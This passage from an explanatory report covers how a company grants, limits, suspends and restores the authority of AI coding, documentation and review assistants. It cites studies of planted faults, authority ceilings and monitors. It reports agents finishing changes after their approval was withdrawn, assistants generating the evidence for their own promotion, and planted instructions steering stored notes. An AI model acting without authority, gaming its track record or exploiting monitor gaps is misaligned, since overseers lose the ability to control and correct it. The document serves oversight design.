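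Agreement is a poor measure when most changes are sound. If 3% of changes contained faults, a reviewer that approved everything would agree with perfect human reviewers 97% of the time and pass a 90% test. Rewind's reviewer also posted its verdicts on the pull requests, where people could read them before deciding. Ruth should hide the review assistant's verdict until Tomasz has recorded his own. She should then look mainly at the faults that one of them caught and the other missed.

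Real faults are rare, so planting faults is much quicker than waiting for real ones. Ruth should plant them herself, because she needs to measure Tomasz's catch rate as much as the assistant's, and he mustn't know which changes are tests. The catch rates may be low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checking AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

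The planted faults must resemble the ones that would hurt the company. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% on bugs that broke an industry's conventions, such as how insurers charge for part of a year. Ruth's set should therefore include mistakes that take knowledge of driving schools to spot, such as charging a learner who cancelled within the free period.

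A handful of planted faults is too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If Tomasz caught 12 of 20, his true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At 36%, 300 tasks in which he found no faults would support only the claim that the assistant's fault rate is below 2.8%.

Planting faults is more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study of several remedies for missed rare targets, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms.

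An AI reviewer may also check more or less depending on how many errors it expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short financial reports with planted errors. The model checked more when the experimenters truthfully told it that the error rate was higher. Ruth should therefore keep the application assistant's good record out of the review assistant's instructions, or the review assistant may check less just as she starts to rely on its checks.

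### How Anthropic widened automated review

Anthropic's practice combines several of these methods. Clinton says the company divides its code into tiers by risk, and that people must approve every change to some codebases. New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, where they post comments for people to approve. The security team tries to slip malicious changes past the AI reviewers. Once a reviewer can approve changes, the company logs its reasons and people recheck a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

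Clinton doesn't specify how much evidence a reviewer needs to leave shadow mode. According to one published result, the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third is a useful gain, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

According to the talk *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), the Claude Code team worked on automated review for more than six months before letting changes to any files skip human review. The team started with files in the product's outer layer where it had seen the automated reviewer catch every issue it was looking for. The owners of the core code still review changes to it by hand.

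When a change causes an incident, the team adjusts the reviewer to catch it and adds the change to a set of tests run on every later version. This stops old mistakes from returning. But because the team has tuned the reviewer to pass these tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence that it will catch new kinds of mistakes.

### What the company reports can support

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that AI approves over 19% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. In a pilot, AI approved more than 100 pull requests, and none were reverted. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 pull requests went from writing to release without human review. Engineers can always ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live.

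By the 3/n rule, an assistant with no reverts in 100 changes could still have a revert rate of 3%. Its fault rate could be higher, since some faults are never reverted.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates don't show whether AI approval is safer than human approval, because people may have approved many of the AI-written changes. Engineers may also have kept the harder work for themselves. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, but Intercom was also changing much else about how it built software during those months.

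*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a more careful comparison at another company, found no such gap. It compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of AI-labelled work, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. It was not possible to tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change, so this evidence is weak too, but it makes a tenfold advantage for AI code harder to accept as reported.

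*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed published promotion system, which can merge code changes without human review. Many of these changes come from runbooks, which are sets of instructions for an AI agent to make one kind of change, such as removing unused code. Each runbook must qualify on its own record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes.

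A model also predicts how risky each change is. Runbooks with a strong record can merge changes in the safest 50%, while others are limited to the safest 20%. Meta caps each runbook's daily merges, from 10 up to 2,000, and leaves a delay after approval during which a person can still reject a change.

The system had merged 331,720 changes by the time of the study. Changes it had reviewed were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had selected these changes because they looked safe, so they should have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause. The figures support the narrower conclusion that a large company can automate a carefully chosen set of low-risk changes without a visible rise in incidents.

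These reports are also less independent than they appear. Clinton and North both cite Intercom's results in support of their own companies' systems.

A controlled test would randomly send half of the changes eligible for AI approval to people instead, then check both groups for faults in the same way. None of the four companies reports doing this. The test would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faults from 1% to 2%. Meta's system reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, but Ruth's company would need well over a year to collect enough changes, so it has to rely on smaller trials. The controlled studies by Shen, Yang and their colleagues, described earlier, measured how well reviewers catch known faults but didn't follow any reviewer after a promotion.

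### A promotion schedule for the booking company

Ruth shouldn't wait for 300 clean merges before she lets the review assistant approve ordinary code. She assumes that the application assistant puts faults in 3% of merges and that Tomasz would catch a fifth of those faults after the review assistant missed them. At those rates, his review would already cost more than it saved, but he would still find about two faults in 300 merges, and the chance of his finding none would be only one in six.

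Ruth can answer the question sooner by planting faults. At a 3% fault rate and a loss of $500 per fault, unreviewed ordinary code would cost the company an average of $15 per merge. Tomasz's review costs $5, so once the assistant has reviewed a change, his review pays only if he alone would catch more than a third of all faults. Ruth can plant 50 faults, have Tomasz and the assistant review each one separately, and count how many only Tomasz catches. If there are ten or fewer, she can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 32%, and that his review saves less than it costs.

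At one planted fault per working day, the trial would take ten weeks. Tomasz has almost no spare review time, so the application assistant would have to open three fewer pull requests a week. During the trial, Tomasz would also review about 670 real merges of ordinary code and should find about 12 faults. If he finds many more, the 3% figure was too low and Ruth has to redo the calculation.

If the review assistant passes, its authority should still grow in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning with aircraft. Test flights can't show that a new type will fly safely for decades, but they may justify six months of flying with a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next period, with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that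 Bishop and colleagues have worked out a version of this reasoning for self-driving cars.

For the first four weeks, the assistant could approve up to five merges a day, or about 100 in total, limited to the wording and layout of screens. If it misses 40% of faults, as Ruth has assumed, about one of those merges will go live with a fault. The calendar and the rest of the ordinary code can follow if nothing unexpected happens. Before then, Ruth must remove the application's permission to delete bookings, or this promotion would open the hidden route she found earlier.

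Tomasz should keep checking two approved merges a day, chosen at random. If the assistant started letting faults through in 10% of merges and he caught half of those he saw, he would have an 87% chance of finding at least one within four weeks. At the expected rate of 1.2%, the chance is 21%. These checks would probably reveal a sharp rise in missed faults but could easily miss a gradual one, so Ruth should keep planting a fault every week or two.

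| Lane | Evidence required | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages from the company's notes | 30 varied edits with no fault found by Ines | Documentation assistant publishes alone; Ines reads a weekly sample |
| Help pages from customers' messages | No record is enough | Ines keeps approving |
| Ordinary application code | Ten weeks in shadow mode; at most 10 of 50 planted faults caught only by Tomasz | Review assistant approves wording and layout for four weeks, then the rest |
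| Login, payments, personal data | 5,400 clean merges | Nothing for about seven years; Tomasz keeps approving |
| Structure of the live database | 20,000 clean scripts | Nothing in practice; Tomasz keeps approving |
| Deleting live data, backups, permissions | No record is enough | People keep doing the work |

Ruth has set an authority ceiling, a limit that good performance can't raise, for tasks where no track record would justify more authority. Tasks involving customers' messages need a ceiling because the messages could contain planted instructions.

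A ceiling also makes sense for the live database, at least for now. Tested backups that cut the loss from a bad script to $2,000 would reduce the requirement from 20,000 clean scripts to 400. Reaching 400 would still take eight years, and the company would almost certainly replace the model long before then. The backups are still more valuable than the record, because they limit the damage from a bad script whenever it occurs.

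## When should authority be cut, suspended or granted again?

The review assistant's ten-week record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, notes, tools and safeguards that produced it. If any of these changes, Ruth may have a different assistant with the same name, and she has to decide whether it should keep the same authority.

The model will change even if the company does nothing, because providers retire old versions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the tasks the success rate fell by at least 20 points, more than chance would explain. They found both gains and losses of this kind on all three tests, for every upgrade they examined. A new model could therefore be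 a better reviewer on average but worse at spotting double bookings.

When a new model replaces an old one, asking it whether it will follow the rules doesn't help. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same role description, memories and rules and ran 5,760 tests. Before each test they asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then pressured it to break a rule. All three models promised to comply, but they behaved differently under pressure. Replacing one model with another changed the agent's behaviour significantly in some cases but not in others. The role description and memories greatly improved one model's compliance and hardly affected the other two, so instructions that worked for the old model may do little for its replacement.

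### Six kinds of change

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sorts the changes that can make a grant outdated into six classes. The examples here come from the booking company.

| Class | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the review assistant's model, or Ruth rewrites its instructions | Measure the assistant again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
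| Capability | The documentation assistant gets a tool that sends email | Work out again what it can do, then narrow its rights or ask for a limited new grant |
| Delegation | The application assistant starts a helper to write tests | Give the helper only what its part of the job needs |
| Task or phase | A script that worked on the test copy is ready for the live database | Require a separate decision before the next phase |
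| Trust context | The application assistant copies a line from a customer's bug report into the notes it reads every session | Record where the text came from, limit what the assistant can save, and review before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | Someone makes a required test optional | Stop, and let only a higher authority change the safeguard |

The classes can overlap, as when a customer's sentence is saved in an assistant's permanent notes. This changes both the trust context and the control state, because a stranger's text may now steer every later session. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates permission to store something from permission to act on it. Ruth could do the same by letting assistants save notes but requiring Tomasz's approval before a note becomes a standing instruction.

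A change of phase is easy to miss because the assistant stays the same. Zhang and Zhang point out that a system that cancels grants only when the list of tools changes would miss it. A system that cancels a grant whenever any byte changes would catch everything, but even correcting a typo in the instructions would cancel the grant. Zhang and Zhang propose specifying in each grant, in advance, which changes will not cancel it.

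### A fixed ceiling

In this model, a person who issues a grant sets three things. The ceiling, B, is the set of effects the assistant may ever cause under the grant. The active authority, P, is the subset of B that the assistant may cause now. The transition envelope lists the changes after which the grant remains valid.

For the review assistant, B could cover approving changes to ordinary application code, with only approval of wording and layout changes active at first. The envelope could allow Tomasz to add tests and Ines to update the help pages, but not allow a new model, new instructions or a change to the approval rules.

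Active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow, or swap one right for another, only when the evidence named in the grant is present, and a monitor outside the assistant's control then cuts the proposal back to whatever lies inside the ceiling:

**P = P proposed ∩ B**

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common". If someone proposes adding authority over the calendar and payments after a good month, the monitor grants authority over the calendar but not payments.

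The envelope works separately. If the provider swaps the model, the monitor suspends the whole grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only approving a new button colour. The effect is still within B, but Ruth never evaluated the assistant with the new model.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an assistant can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that people have issued. They call this non-amplification. It rests on four assumptions:

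- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- The monitor's account of a request covers everything the action will really do.
- All active authority, including any that one assistant passes to another, lies inside a ceiling that a person issued.
- The assistant can't alter the monitor.

The proof is a chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

**actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B**

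The first link in the chain is the second assumption. The second link holds because the monitor admits only requests inside the active authority, and the third link holds because the monitor has cut P back to B. The chain applies to every protected effect because all of them pass through the monitor.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The hidden route to the bookings violates it, because a monitor that detected only a change to the calendar folder would miss that the new code deletes live data. The theorem doesn't protect against this deletion until Ruth removes the application's permission to delete bookings. It also covers only individual effects, so an assistant with permission to read a secret and to send a message could still leak the secret.

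### May a good record raise the ceiling?

Some earned-autonomy schemes remove the last limit on an assistant that performs well. Zhang and Zhang object that the assistant often produces the evidence for its own promotion, such as completed tasks and passing tests. If it can produce all the evidence each promotion requires, the protection against a compromised assistant is only as strong as the limits at the highest level it could reach, whatever level it holds today. A good record is also weak evidence of how the assistant would respond to planted instructions.

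Below a fixed ceiling, Ruth can use the same evidence, ordinary test results and correction rates, to decide how much of B is active, as long as she chose a B whose misuse the company could survive. At worst, a misleading record would result in all of B being active, and she accepted that possibility when she issued the grant.

Defenders of earned autonomy can reply that people may issue a new grant with a higher ceiling. Zhang and Zhang allow this, and the Digital Apprentice rule already requires a person to authorise each promotion. The remaining disagreement is about what the person does. If Ruth signs whenever the correction rate falls below 5%, the assistant's record sets the ceiling and her signature only delays the promotion.

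A new grant should therefore require two kinds of evidence. One is a measurement the assistant couldn't influence, such as faults Ruth planted or an attack test somebody else ran. The other is a reason to think the company could now withstand the worst use of the wider authority. For the live database, a rehearsal that successfully restored every booking would come closer to showing this than 400 clean scripts would.

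Zhang and Zhang's contribution is the argument that the limit and the reward for good work need separate rules. They give no general method for choosing B, and they haven't measured how often grants go out of date in practice or how much work their scheme would interrupt.

### Cutting quickly and restoring slowly

Active authority tends to rise to the ceiling because evidence that once justified a right stays on file. Zhang and Zhang recommend dropping rights that an assistant hasn't used recently. This reduces the harm from ordinary accidents but doesn't change the worst case, because an assistant that earned a right once could earn it again.

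Demotion for poor work should be faster than promotion. Wrongly suspending the review assistant costs Ruth some of Tomasz's time, at $5 a review, while wrongly leaving it in place lets faults reach customers. Promotion also requires many results, but a single approval that exposes learners' personal data is reason enough to suspend the assistant.

Ruth needs different limits for suspending and restoring the review assistant's rights, or the assistant will repeatedly lose and regain them. Suppose it steadily catches 60% of faults and she tests it each month with 20 new planted ones. If she suspended it whenever it caught fewer than 12 and restored it whenever it caught 12 or more, it would fail about 40% of the tests by chance alone. If she instead suspended it at seven or fewer and restored it only after it caught at least ten in two tests in a row, it would lose its rights in about 2% of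 tests. An assistant whose catch rate had dropped to 30% would lose them in 77%.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule called TRAP, which cuts authority quickly and restores it slowly. It combines three readings, each between 0 and 1:

**score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk**

The score maps to one of six levels of authority. An agent rises one level after three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent drops immediately to the level the new score supports. Otherwise, the agent stays at its current level.

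The test of TRAP used 100 simulated histories of 100 steps each, in which conditions worsened at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. It compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that required three readings in a row to raise or lower authority. TRAP cut authority in the same step as a sudden decline, two steps sooner than the symmetric rule. It also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 steps of recovery instead of 17.1, but more of its increases came while trust was still low.

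Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over several steps. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 20, in which the agent held more authority than its score supported.

| Decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

When the decline took ten or twenty steps, TRAP never cut authority, because it does so only when a single drop exceeds 0.10, and none did. Shihab and colleagues suggest also checking the score's level but haven't tested this. Everything in the study was simulated, including the readings, and the authority levels carried no real permissions. But the failure follows from the rule itself, so it would occur in any system that reacts only to sudden drops.

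An assistant's performance can decline slowly even if its model doesn't change, for example when its notes fill up with outdated remarks or the program gains features that its tests don't cover. Ruth therefore needs both triggers. A serious wrong approval or an attempt to get around a blocked action should return the review assistant to an advisory role the same day, and the monthly test should catch a gradual decline. That test takes none of Tomasz's time. Shen and colleagues measured a cost of twelve cents a review for their strongest reviewer, so at that rate 20 planted faults would cost $2.40 to review. Ruth would also need time to write them.

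### When true evidence stops applying

Suppose the company starts selling to motorcycle schools, where one instructor teaches two learners at once. The review assistant's record is still accurate, but the planted faults were all designed for lessons with one learner per instructor. Although the assistant and its tools haven't changed, the record doesn't support letting it approve calendar changes for the new customers.

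Shajari builds a system of authorisation around this distinction. Evidence counts only if it is both valid (genuine and not out of date) and applicable to present conditions. Such evidence supports claims, such as "this reviewer catches calendar faults", and a policy converts the claims into authority below a fixed ceiling. Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier version of the ceiling, and adds a record of the claim each right depends on, the evidence for each claim, and the conditions that evidence assumed.

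Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the system removed the agent's right to trade live and cut its maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000, even though the agent and its evidence were unchanged. The system restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect.

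The policy made a large difference. With the same evidence and market change, a more tolerant policy left the agent trading live with a $5,000 limit. Evidence alone doesn't determine how far to cut authority, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

These tests confirm that the software follows its specification in one field. They don't show that it prevents harm, and the system can react only to dependencies that someone has listed. It would still help Ruth to list, next to each grant, the model version, instructions, test set and kind of customer that the evidence came from. When one of these changes, she can recheck only the grants that depend on it.

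### An approval withdrawn too late

Tomasz approves a database script at ten o'clock. Five minutes later Ines tells him that a school is importing its bookings, so he withdraws the approval. But the release system has already read the approval and is waiting for a backup to finish, and it runs the script at ten past ten.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12, the product ran something the approval had not covered, such as a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script. The advisories show that these failures happen, but they don't show how common they are, because 13 of the 17 concern a single product.

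Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent got no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the current status in the rest. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority.

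| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some runs on security grounds. Without a signal, an agent often had no way to know about the change. In 14 of the 36 cases, however, it could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight of those cases and Sonnet 5.5 in nine. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

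A notice is therefore worth sending, but it can arrive after the agent's last chance to read it. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes the change must check the approval and make the change in a single indivisible step. In one set of tests, a separate check shortly before the change refused changes whose approval was already gone, but let through every change whose approval the owner withdrew between the check and the change. The single-step version refused those too.

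In one test with coding agents, the server at first checked only the state of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn. All 12 passed their software tests, so they would have looked successful from test results alone. When the server also checked the approval, none went out. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions advised.

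The service must also find a single approval that is both still in force and for the current version. Suppose Tomasz approved version 7 of a script, and Ruth approved version 8 but then withdrew her approval. A check that tests the two conditions separately could find an approval still in force (Tomasz's) and an approval for the current version (Ruth's), and run version 8 although nobody now approves it.

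Commit-time authorisation protects only changes that go through the checking service, and only against conditions that someone has written into its policy. If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, the first can issue a short-lived, single-use permit, but the permit may remain usable briefly after someone withdraws the approval. Ruth can avoid that gap by keeping the approvals in the release system itself. The system would lock the approval record, check that Tomasz has approved this exact script, and run the script before releasing the lock. If Tomasz withdrew his approval, he would then know whether he had stopped the script or acted too late.

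### One upgrade, three grants

Suppose the documentation, application and review assistants share a model, the database assistant uses another, and the provider replaces the shared model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) prescribes suspending any agent whose model changes, discarding its old baseline, and reinstating the agent only after it passes a new evaluation, with no exceptions for the most sensitive agents. The review assistant should be treated this way, but suspending all three would stop low-risk work.

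Ruth should ask why she granted each right. The application assistant may write on a branch because nothing there reaches customers until someone approves it, which is still true with the new model. The documentation assistant may publish alone because of its 30 clean edits, and the review assistant may approve code because of its ten-week trial. Those two rights depend on the old model's record, so she should suspend them.

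| Lane | Who covers it during the recheck | What ends the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages from the company's notes | Documentation assistant drafts; Ines approves | 30 varied edits with no fault, about two days |
| Application code on a branch | Application assistant, as before | No cover needed |
| Merging ordinary application code | Tomasz approves; review assistant only comments | Review assistant passes its old test, and two weeks of merges show no clear rise in faults |
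| Login, payments, personal data | Tomasz, as before | No cover needed |
| Structure of the live database | Database assistant prepares scripts and Tomasz releases them, as before | No cover needed |

Ines has 20 extra edits to approve each day, which take her more than three hours at ten minutes each. Tomasz is back to approving all 17 merges a day, so Ruth should approve the two he won't have time for when the weekly database script arrives. If Tomasz and Ruth are both away, merges should wait. The database assistant should not take over the suspended reviewer's approval rights for the fortnight, because it hasn't been tested as a reviewer.

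Suspending the review assistant means taking away its Write role and stopping any session still running. It may also have approved pull requests that nobody has merged yet. Ruth should dismiss those approvals herself instead of assuming that removing the role cancelled them.

The review assistant's recheck can be much quicker than its original trial, because Ruth still has the 50 planted faults and a record of which ones Tomasz caught. She can give the same faults to the new model and again require that it miss at most ten of those Tomasz caught. She should add 50 sound changes, since a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise pass. Answers vary from run to run, so she should run each case five times and use the average. That makes 500 reviews, or about $60 at twelve cents each. She must store the faults where no assistant can read them.

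She should run the whole set with the instructions the assistant will use in practice. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that when models judged the relevance of search results, moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the previously correct judgements. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 lost 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. She also has no reliable way to find the cases that got worse without running them all. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several possible predictors, including the new model's confidence, and none worked for every kind of task.

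The assistants' stored notes also need a check. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) finds that how memory fails after an upgrade depends on how it is stored, and that shortened notes may have lost information that a new model can't reconstruct. Ruth could ask the application assistant ten questions about past decisions and compare its answers with the originals.

The application assistant keeps its rights, but its new fault rate still matters because the review assistant earned approval authority on the assumption that 3% of merges contain a fault. If the new model doubled that to 6%, Tomasz's extra review would be worthwhile whenever he alone caught more than a sixth of the faults, instead of a third. A reviewer that just passed its test, with ten of the 50 faults caught only by Tomasz, would no longer be good enough, even if it had not changed.

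In two weeks Tomasz will review about 140 ordinary merges and, at the usual rate, should find two or three faults. Finding six or more would be a reason for him to keep reviewing these merges. But even if the fault rate doubled, he would find that many only about 40% of the time, so the review assistant should resume with wording and layout changes first, while he continues his two random checks a day.

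Ruth can avoid most of this disruption if the provider lets customers stay on a dated version of a model. The existing grants then stay in force while she tests the new version in shadow mode, and she can move the assistants over one at a time before the old version is retired. The review assistant should move first, while the writing assistants are still on a model whose fault rate she knows.
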